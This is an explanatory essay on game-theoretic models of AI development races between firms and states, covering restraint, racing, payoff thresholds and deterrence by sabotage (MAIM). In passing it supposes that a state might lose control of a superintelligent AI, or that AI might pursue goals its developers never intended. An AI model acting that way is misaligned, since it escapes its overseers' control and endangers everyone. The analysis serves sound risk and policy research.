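# AI development as a repeated race with rising stakes: equilibrium and stability

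## What a race model contains and what equilibrium means

An AI race is a contest over time between firms, or between states, that build advanced artificial intelligence. Progress by one contestant changes what the others want to do next, and being ahead brings customers, influence and perhaps military power. But a system too advanced to control could harm everyone, including the winner. Each developer therefore faces a repeated choice between racing, which means developing at full speed, and pacing, which means advancing its most capable systems only as fast as safety work advances. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, publicly called for pacing, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out one obstacle, which is that a firm that slows down may hand the lead to a firm that does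 not.

Game theory studies decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A game consists of players, the moves open to them, and payoffs, numbers that rank how much each player likes each result. A strategy is a plan that specifies a move for every situation that could arise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good, or even tolerable, for the players.

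### One table, four games

The smallest model of a race has two players, who each choose once, at the same time, between holding back and racing. By convention four letters stand for a player's payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | R (reward) | S (sucker) |
| **Player races** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

Everything depends on how the four payoffs rank. Take the numbers 5, 3, 1 and 0 and deal them out in different orders, and four different games result:

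| Game | Ranking | T, R, P, S | Equilibria without chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 5, 1, 0 | Both hold back; both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | One races and the other holds back (two ways) |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | 5, 1, 3, 0 | Both race |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better move whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, a player gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the player gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 1 each, though they would each get 3 if both held back.

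The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's two hunters, who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. Restraint is the best reply to restraint, and the only obstacle is doubt about what the other player will do. With the numbers above, a player should hold back if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability above one third. In chicken, named after the contest between two drivers on a collision course, the threshold is also one third, but a player should race when the probability is above it. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which each player chooses at random, racing with probability two thirds, so both race with probability four ninths. Deadlock involves no dilemma, because both players race and prefer that outcome to joint restraint.

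*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that sorts AI risks by the game they resemble, counts 144 strategically distinct games with two players and two moves, of which 12 treat the players alike. These four games are enough to show what people disagree about. Each of the last three differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of two adjacent payoffs, and beliefs about danger can reverse that order. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, racing by either firm brings an expected loss of d on both. T falls to 5 − d while R stays at 3, so a loss of more than 2 turns the game into a stag hunt. Suppose instead that the loss arises only when both race, say because neither then has time to check its work. Then only P falls, and a loss of more than 1 turns the game into chicken. Two people who agree on every fact about the AI market can therefore recommend opposite policies because they disagree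 about how a disaster would happen.

A recent model of AI development contains a Deadlock. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, with payoffs in each round of T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. These payoffs follow if the two players share a market worth 4 per round in proportion to their speed, the unsafe developer moves 1.5 times as fast, and working safely costs 1. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also divides the market by speed, over a fixed number of rounds. In a single round, neither player has reason to regret racing. The dilemma comes from a risk that builds up over the whole race. A player that wins or ties may suffer a setback, and the probability rises with the share of unsafe rounds, up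 to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. If a setback costs a player all its earnings, two players who always race keep an average of 1.8 per round when the maximum is 10 percent and 0.8 when it is 60 percent, while two who always play safe keep 1. The ranking for a round can therefore differ from the ranking for the race, and anyone who uses a single payoff table to argue about AI should make clear which of the two it describes.

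### What repetition adds

The players can also play the prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 repeatedly. Game theorists call a single round the stage game and the whole series a repeated game. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, for example, the race ended with probability 0.2 after each round beyond the fifth, so a participant who cared equally about all rounds would have had a δ of 0.8 from then on.

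When the race is repeated, developers can try to deter each other from racing by threatening to race in later rounds. The simplest such threat is grim trigger, in which each developer holds back until anyone races, then races in every round after that.

Holding back for ever pays R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

Racing now, and facing a racing rival ever after, pays T + δP/(1 − δ).

The first is at least as large as the second exactly when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

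At a discount factor of 0.8 restraint is worth 15 and defection 9. At 0.4 restraint is worth 5 and defection about 5.7, and the bargain collapses. No cleverer threat would lower the threshold, because a player can always secure 1 per round by racing, and grim trigger already pushes a defector down to that. (If the payoffs grow from round to round the calculation changes, and the direction of the change depends on which of them grows.)

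The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone had published one. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that the threat of returning permanently to the one-round equilibrium can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to it, provided they discount the future little enough. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that two sufficiently patient players can get any feasible average payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets more than the other could hold it down to. The same is true with more players under a mild extra condition. The punishments Fudenberg and Maskin use last only a set number of rounds, and a player that fails to carry out a punishment becomes the next target.

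In the example, the folk theorem covers both permanent restraint, with a payoff of 3 each, and taking turns at racing, with an average payoff of about 2.5 each. Under grim trigger, turn-taking requires a discount factor of only 0.25, so firms too impatient for permanent restraint may still be able to sustain it. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium at any discount factor. The folk theorem therefore shows that restraint is possible among patient rivals, but gives no reason to expect it.

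Agreements that rest on threats have two further weaknesses. First, cooperation fails if the firms know which round is the last. Nobody can punish what happens in the last round, so both race in it. Nothing done in the round before can then affect the last one, so both race in that round too, and so on back to the start. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often cooperate in long finite games anyway, and that in theory a small doubt about whether the opponent is fully rational can restore cooperation. Second, grim trigger also hurts the firm that uses it. After a defection, both firms earn 1 per round, though they could agree to forget it and earn 3. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that players who can talk after a defection may well agree to forgive it, and that in many games this prospect limits how much cooperation the threat can support.

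### Why a race is not a repeated game

In a repeated game, two firms face the same payoffs each year, whatever they did the year before. In an AI race, a lead gained by racing changes what each side can earn later, and the race may end because someone wins or because a disaster ends it for everyone.

Stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, cover both situations. Shapley added a state to the stage game, which describes whatever currently affects the payoffs. The players' moves determine the next state, sometimes together with chance. A repeated game is the special case with only one state. Fudenberg and Koh's race is similar but runs in continuous time, and its state consists of three numbers: the two firms' capabilities and a safety threshold that rises at a fixed speed. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable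 firm is above the threshold, both firms face a positive hazard, which is the rate at which disaster arrives per unit of time, given that it has not arrived yet. Capabilities never fall, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Because of that irreversibility, we can't assume the folk theorem applies. In *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) prove a version for stochastic games in which no single player can prevent the others from returning the game to any earlier state. They warn that the equilibria may look very different from those of a repeated game when one move can have permanent effects.

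A small change to the example shows how large the difference is. Suppose a firm that races while its rival holds back gains a permanent lead. In every later round the leader gets w and the laggard gets nothing, whatever either does. If both race, they stay level. Racing against a rival that holds back now pays 5 + δw/(1 − δ), and the threshold for restraint becomes (T − R)/(T − w). With w = 1 it is 0.5, as before, and with w = 2 it is two thirds. Once w reaches 3, the value of joint restraint, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Patience sustained restraint in the repeated game because a defector lost future payoffs, but here a larger w reduces that loss, and at w = 3 the loss is zero.

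### Three kinds of equilibrium

The prisoner's dilemma above, repeated with a discount factor of 0.8, is enough to separate the three concepts that race models use.

Suppose both firms play tit for tat, holding back in the first round and then copying the rival's last move. Each earns 15 in total. Against such a rival, a firm would earn 9 by always racing and about 13.9 by racing every other round. Neither firm gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose the rival races once by mistake. If the other firm follows tit for tat, it races in return, and the two then take turns racing forever, which earns it about 13.9. It would earn 15 by overlooking the mistake, so it would rather not carry out the threat that sustained the equilibrium.

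Subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, even those the players never expected to reach. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, once both firms are racing forever, a firm that held back alone would get 0 instead of 1. *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1990) gives conditions under which Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium allow exactly the same payoffs if players are patient enough, meaning that the discount factor exceeds a computable threshold.

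A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which choices depend only on the current state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, sum up the idea as "bygones are bygones". They argue that it describes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and that it often leaves far fewer equilibria to choose between. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has only one state, so each firm must act the same way in every round, and the only Markov-perfect equilibrium is for both to race. Grim trigger is ruled out because it responds to a past defection that no longer affects anyone's payoffs.

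When one firm races while the other holds back, the lead it gains becomes part of the state. In the version with a permanent lead worth w = 1, "hold back while level" is a Markov strategy because it depends only on the state, and two firms that follow it are in a Markov-perfect equilibrium if δ is at least 0.5. Two firms that always race are in one as well. Markov perfection allows this kind of restraint but rules out restraint that rests only on promises and grudges, which is a severe restriction to place on companies that make public commitments to each other. Fudenberg and Koh therefore work out the Markov-perfect equilibria of their race first, then ask what strategies with a longer memory, such as grim trigger, can add.

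Writers on AI races also use "stable" in several senses. An outcome is self-enforcing if no player gains by departing from it alone, which is the definition of Nash equilibrium. It is self-restoring if play returns to it after a mistake or a shock. Cooperation between two grim-trigger players is not self-restoring, because they never cooperate again after one of them defects, even by mistake. A strategy resists invasion if, when nearly everyone uses it, a few newcomers with a different strategy do worse and disappear. In the sense that comes from nuclear strategy, a balance between two powers is stable if neither would gain by striking first.

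## The view that racing is the only equilibrium

Many advocates of racing believe that joint restraint in AI cannot be self-enforcing, because each side gains by racing whatever the other does. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about the contest between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. He wrote that the hope of an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful" to him. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, quotes this remark and disputes it.

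In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best move whatever the rival does. Over many rounds, the threat of later punishment might still sustain restraint. But people who think racing is the only equilibrium expect the first developer of AGI to win so decisively that its rivals will have no later round in which to punish it.

### Patent races

Economists first studied such contests as patent races, in which firms spend money on research and only the first to make an invention gets the patent. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, showed how a small lead can end a race. Suppose two firms can work equally fast and each sees what the other is doing. A firm that is slightly ahead can match any burst of effort by its rival and stay ahead. The laggard expects to spend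 money and win nothing, so it quits, and the leader can then slow down. Competition remains intense only if the laggard can jump ahead, for example by speeding up before the leader notices.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly found that in a race without luck, one firm gives up at once and the other proceeds as if it were alone. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) lets chance affect each firm's progress. The firm that is behind may then keep going, though the leader makes the greater effort. Both try harder as the gap between them narrows.

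For AI, this suggests that developers race hardest when they are close, because a little extra speed is then most likely to decide who wins. It also suggests that the race may slow once one developer has a clear lead. But a patent race costs the firms only money. If AI developers gain speed by cutting safety work, disaster may come before anyone is far enough ahead to slow down.

### Safety as the price of speed

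*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, called enmity, measures how much less a team values a rival's success than its own. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

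Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ.

Overtaking pays the runner-up just under s − Δ.

Conceding pays it s(1 − e).

The runner-up has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants its AI to work, so it chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up from overtaking. That level is Δ/e, capped at 1, which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues give.

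With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60 percent. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to just below 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by conceding (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent. If the teams are level, safety falls to zero at any positive enmity, because each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other, just as either of two shops with identical goods can take all the customers by charging a cent less.

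More teams usually make matters worse, because they shrink the expected gap between the best two. For n teams that gap averages μ/(n + 1). If μ is 0.5 and e is 1, the probability of disaster is 83 percent with two teams and 92 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. (They also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other.)

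The model is static, so each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond if a rival cuts corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts, each responding to the last, but they calculate only where that process would end. They therefore do not rule out restraint sustained by the threat of later retaliation, or by a shared danger that grows as the race continues, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

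In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a reckless loser does no harm. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes instead that the most reckless developer sets the risk for everyone. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but beyond some unknown limit they cause a catastrophe. If a rival has dropped all its restrictions, a developer that keeps its own is more likely to lose and makes nobody safer. It is therefore always an equilibrium for every developer to drop all restrictions.

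Whether racing is the only equilibrium depends on how much a small advantage matters. A developer's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its technology raised to a power α. Against one rival, a developer whose technology is 1 percent stronger has a 50.2 percent chance of winning if α is 1 and a 73 percent chance if α is 100. Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe. Two developers will then keep to a given level of restriction only if loosening it by 1 percent would cut the chance of survival by about 0.02 percent when α is 1, or by 2.4 percent when α is 100. However small the prize, complete recklessness is the only equilibrium if α is large enough. So racing can be the only equilibrium even when developers care more about survival than about winning, as long as each small cut in safety brings a large gain and adds only a little risk.

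Polborn's historical example is the American atomic bomb project. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk a bomb that set off the oceans. He later agreed to go ahead if the probability of this was below about three in a million. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so precisely.

He also finds that two rivals can be more dangerous than many, because a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins when there are many competitors. His condition for restraint implies that a third developer reduces the pressure to loosen if the harm from a catastrophe is greater than the value of the prize, and increases it if the harm is smaller.

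In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes into speed, and AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda's explanation, in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a firm that drops out would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

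Even in this model, the intensity of the race can vary. If one firm can credibly commit to slower and safer development, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they may also make it safer because each firm can do more safety work.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter anyone

In financial economics, a firm that can invest now or later holds a real option. The more uncertain the returns, the more the firm gains by waiting to learn more before it spends money it cannot get back. Few investments are as uncertain as AGI, so the theory seems to predict delay. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead.

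Tan considers two states that each decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe AGI is worth V to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other. An unsafe AGI causes both states a loss of D.

Deploying first pays πV − (1 − π)D − I.

Letting the rival deploy first pays −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and a state prefers to go first whenever πV is greater than I. Let I = 10, V = 100, D = 200 and π = 0.2, so that deployment has an 80 percent chance of ending in disaster. Going first has an expected payoff of −150, and going second has one of −160. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −1,590 and −1,600, and the gap would still be 10. Tan's "suicide region" is the range of V in which states deploy even though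 they expect a net loss. With D at 200, it runs from 50 to 850.

A state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.3 and its rival's with probability 0.2, the advantage of going first rises from 10 to 40. A worse disaster then strengthens the motive to race, and if D, the harm from a disaster, is 2,000, the advantage is 220. Tan therefore doubts that a limited accident would slow the race. States would fear disaster more, but they would not find second place any more attractive.

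The cancellation works only if the rival will deploy anyway. Suppose each state gets 0 if both wait. A state that deploys alone then gets −150 instead. If both rush, and each has an even chance of being first, each has an expected payoff of −155. In the notation of the four basic games, T = −150, R = 0, P = −155 and S = −160. This is a stag hunt, so joint waiting is also an equilibrium.

Tan's conclusion can hold despite this objection, but the argument needs an extra step. Safety research makes deployment safer over time, so a day should come when going first is profitable. Each state will then want to deploy just before its rival. Since both foresee this, each wants to move earlier still, and the reasoning repeats until they reach a date when going first is no better than going second. Cooperation collapses by similar reasoning in a repeated game with a known last round. To avoid moving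 ever earlier, the states would have to settle in advance who will deploy or who will benefit. Tan shows that dividing the prize equally would remove the motive to race, since nobody would incur I just to be first.

Tan also proposes making whoever deploys AGI financially liable for a disaster. In the example, a liability of more than 12.5 would make each state prefer second place. But it is hard to see who could collect that much from a powerful state, or from anyone after a global catastrophe.

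### At what risk racing stops being dominant

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reduces much of the dispute to one inequality. The three work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and offer their model as a neutral framework for people who disagree about AGI. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

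If the rival accelerates, a country does better to accelerate too, because it bears c in any case. If the rival stays at the baseline pace, acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, but it also brings on c. Racing is therefore dominant only if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, the left side is 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 20 and a stag hunt if c is greater than 20.

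*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes instead that no AGI arrives unless somebody races to build it. Let q be the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe, W the gain from winning, and D the loss from a catastrophe. A side that builds AGI alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, while joint restraint gives it 0. Racing stops being dominant once q exceeds W/(W + D). This formula does not include what a side would lose if its rival won, so fear of a rival's victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does raise how much each side must trust the other before it will hold back.

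The table gives the probability of catastrophe above which racing is no longer dominant. In the right-hand column, A − B is the gain from winning, and c is the increase in the probability of catastrophe from acceleration, multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe.

| Cost of a catastrophe relative to the gain from winning | AGI comes only if someone races (*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*) | AGI comes anyway (Abraham and colleagues, with x = 0.25) |
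|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 25% |
| 3 times | 25% | 8.3% |
| 9 times | 10% | 2.8% |
| 99 times | 1% | 0.25% |

The thresholds in the right-hand column are lower because a country that accelerates gains less. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 percent, whereas in the LessWrong post a side that builds AGI alone is certain to be first. The difference matters at risk levels that experts mention. Tan cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. If racing accounted for all of that risk, and a catastrophe were nine times as bad as victory is good, racing would be dominant in the middle column but not in the right-hand one.

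Above the threshold, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back, as in any stag hunt. If the left side is 20, as before, the country should hold back when that probability is greater than 20/c. The probability must exceed one half at c = 40, but only one tenth at c = 200. Greater danger therefore reduces the trust that restraint requires, as long as both countries recognise the danger. Abraham and colleagues accordingly emphasise ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

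Abraham and colleagues also examine a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, these returns outweigh everything else. Grim trigger can then sustain restraint if both countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both accelerate. The more likely AGI is to arrive in the next round, the fewer rounds of punishment a defecting country expects, and the more the size of the prize matters. They hold the chance of arrival constant, though they note that it may rise as knowledge accumulates.

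*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the payoffs that advocates of racing assume. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. It lowers P to 1, because a race would leave less time for safety research and diplomacy and would make nuclear war more likely. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. It then lowers T to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the others. Its rivals may be only slightly behind, and could steal the system or sabotage the project.

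T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, now equals R, the payoff when both hold back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But a country with these payoffs never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races. T would have to be at least slightly below R for the game to be a stag hunt. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and their arguments may well justify putting T below R, but a tie gives a country very little reason to hold back.

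Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) likewise deny that the United States and China are in a race, or that such a race is worth running.

Disagreement about the danger makes restraint harder than the table suggests, because one country can keep the race going by itself. If a catastrophe in Abraham and colleagues' model is nine times as bad as victory is good, a country that thinks acceleration adds a 1 percent risk will race whatever its rival does. The rival may put the added risk at 20 percent, about seven times the threshold, but it expects the first country to race and cannot prevent the danger by holding back alone, so it races too. The only equilibrium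 is for both to race.

A model with only two moves can also make racing look like a bigger step than it is. A developer can usually make a smaller cut, such as shortening a test by a week, which adds little risk but could decide a close race. In Polborn's model, such cuts can leave even rivals who greatly fear a catastrophe with no safeguards, because they weigh each cut by the risk it adds rather than by the overall risk. If AI development works this way, the case for restraint depends less on how bad a catastrophe would be than on whether a small lead is decisive.

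## The view that threats of sabotage can keep the race stable

A state that fears its rival's progress can race, hold back, or sabotage the rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this third option could keep the race stable. They expect states to sabotage any AI project through which a rival seeks to dominate them, and since every state can foresee this, all should be deterred from starting one. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

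If MAIM works, it removes a main obstacle to restraint. Unlike grim trigger, sabotage doesn't need a later round to punish a defector, because it takes effect before anyone has won.

### What the threat requires

Hendrycks and colleagues most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. This could produce superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might develop weapons that undermine even nuclear deterrence. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger its allies as well. A promise to use the technology peacefully would therefore not reassure its rivals or its allies.

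The threat of sabotage can prevent such a bid for dominance only if rivals can detect and stop it, the conflict stays limited, and both sides know all this. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals can at present detect and stop such a bid, because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are hard to hide or shield.

A simple calculation shows how hard these two conditions are to meet. Suppose a state gains W if its bid succeeds, loses L if it fails, and gets 0 if it holds back. Its rival notices a bid with probability v and stops a noticed bid with probability k.

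Bidding pays (1 − vk)W − vkL.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from making a bid if vk is at least W/(W + L). Here v is the chance that the rival notices the bid, k is the chance that it stops a bid it has noticed, W is what the state gains if the bid succeeds, and L is what it loses if the bid fails. If W is 100 and L is 20, the rival must stop about 83 percent of bids. A rival that notices 90 percent of bids and stops 90 percent of those stops only 81 percent overall, so the state will still bid. If L is 100 instead, stopping half of all bids is enough.

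The rival must also be willing to carry out the threat. Suppose it would lose 100 if the bid succeeded, and sabotage works nine times in ten, so sabotage saves it 90 on average. If sabotage has a 5 percent chance of starting a war in which the rival would lose 1,000, the expected loss from war is 50, and the rival goes ahead. At 10 percent, the expected loss is 100, and the rival prefers to do nothing. The threat is then not credible, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium can depend on it. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on an escalation ladder, a sequence of responses that starts with covert sabotage and leaves physical attack as a last resort.

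The last condition is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the facts, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In the first example, a rival that notices 95 percent of bids can deter them. But if the state believes its rival notices only half of them, it will bid and the rival will attack, even though neither would have acted if both had known the true figure.

Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, so its weapons must survive that attack, whereas under MAIM it stops a rival's project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM works even if the victim cannot tell who sabotaged it, since it loses the project either way. They are right about deterring bids for AI dominance, but anonymity makes it harder to keep the conflict limited. The victim may retaliate against the wrong country,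 and a state that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to spare harmless projects.

### Sabotage as a move in the game

Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) treats sabotage as something states may do all the time. It models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, a one-round prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other.

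An example with illustrative numbers, which are not Root's, shows how this can happen. Growth is worth 3 to each state. Sabotage costs the victim 3 and gives the saboteur a net gain of 2 by improving its relative position. In the usual prisoner's dilemma notation, the payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. Sabotage adds 2 to a state's payoff whatever its rival does, so both states choose it and each gets 2 instead of 3. Sabotage stops being dominant only if its cost to the saboteur outweighs the gain in position.

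Root next adds the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and finds that they strengthen the incentive to compete. Suppose that in the example each state has a 5 percent chance per round of a breakthrough unless its rival sabotages it, and that the two never succeed in the same round. The state that makes a breakthrough gains 20 and the other loses 20. Joint restraint still yields 3 on average, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out. But sabotage now removes a 5 percent risk of losing 20, so its advantage over restraint rises from 2 to 3. T becomes 6 and S becomes −1.

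Root finds that repetition adds to the instability, though one might expect it to help patient rivals. The example suggests one possible reason. Without the weapon, and with a discount factor of 0.8, two states that play grim trigger get 15 each from permanent restraint, while a state that sabotages first gets 13, so restraint holds. If a breakthrough ends the game, and each round of joint restraint has a 10 percent chance of being the last, restraint is worth only 10.7, against 13.6 for sabotage. Restraint collapses because the weapon makes sabotage more tempting today and makes the states less likely to be around to enjoy the rewards of cooperation.

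Root also adds pre-emptive strikes, which bring a different problem. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates the game of building nuclear weapons from the game of using them. The second is a stag hunt in which each state chooses whether to wait or strike. Suppose a state loses 30 if it strikes, whatever its rival does, and 50 if it waits while the rival strikes, and nobody loses anything if both wait. A state should then strike if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to strike. If waiting while the rival strikes would mean losing 300, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Each side knows that the other is making the same calculation, so one false alarm could start a war.

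Root's final, more hopeful extension adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both states, such as the misuse or spread of powerful AI, or AI that pursues goals its developers never intended. He concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. In the example, suppose sabotage by either state adds an expected loss of d to both, perhaps because hostile states do not share safety research. Joint restraint then becomes an equilibrium even in a single round once d reaches 2, or 3 if there is a breakthrough weapon. Mutual sabotage also remains an equilibrium, so each state would still have to trust the other.

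Root's first game also points to a weakness in MAIM. A threat deters only if those who comply are safe, but in that game a state gains by sabotaging its rival even when the rival holds back. The state in the earlier example gains 100 from a successful bid and loses 20 from a failed one. If it expects sabotage half the time even when it makes no bid, holding back is worth −10 instead of 0, and the rival must stop 92 percent of bids instead of 83 percent to deter it. For MAIM to work, states must leave each other's ordinary AI development alone, even when they could gain by damaging it.

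### Reasons to hurry and to strike first

The threat of sabotage makes speed more valuable. Suppose that a rival has a 10 percent chance of stopping a project each month. A careful project that takes 24 months then has an 8 percent chance of finishing, and one that takes 12 months has a 28 percent chance. With the same gain of 100 and loss of 20, the slow project has an expected payoff of about −10 and the fast one about 14, so the threat deters only the slow project. If the state saves those 12 months by skipping safety tests, MAIM has made a disaster more likely.

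The state that makes the threat may also feel that it must hurry. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will bid for dominance next year, which would cause the threatening state a loss of 100. Sabotage would work with probability 0.9 now, but the rival is protecting its data centres, so the probability will fall to 0.3 next year. Let C be the loss from the conflict that sabotage sets off.

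Sabotage now costs C + 2 on average.

Waiting, and acting only if the rival bids, costs 0.2C + 14.

The state does better to strike now if C is less than 15, even though its rival will probably never make a bid. If sabotage would still work with probability 0.9 next year, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.2C + 2, and the state would do better to wait whatever the value of C. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this temptation to act "before their window closes". For example, Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

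Protecting a project against sabotage, or "hardening" it, is therefore one of the most dangerous things a state can do under MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattack and other lesser forms of sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack will remain, which they call "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. They expect states to be reluctant to harden because it takes time and money away from research. But a state that can sabotage others and is itself safe from sabotage has a clear advantage, so each state has a reason to harden first. Companies also need to protect their systems from criminals, and a rival may not be able to tell this from preparation for a bid for AI dominance.

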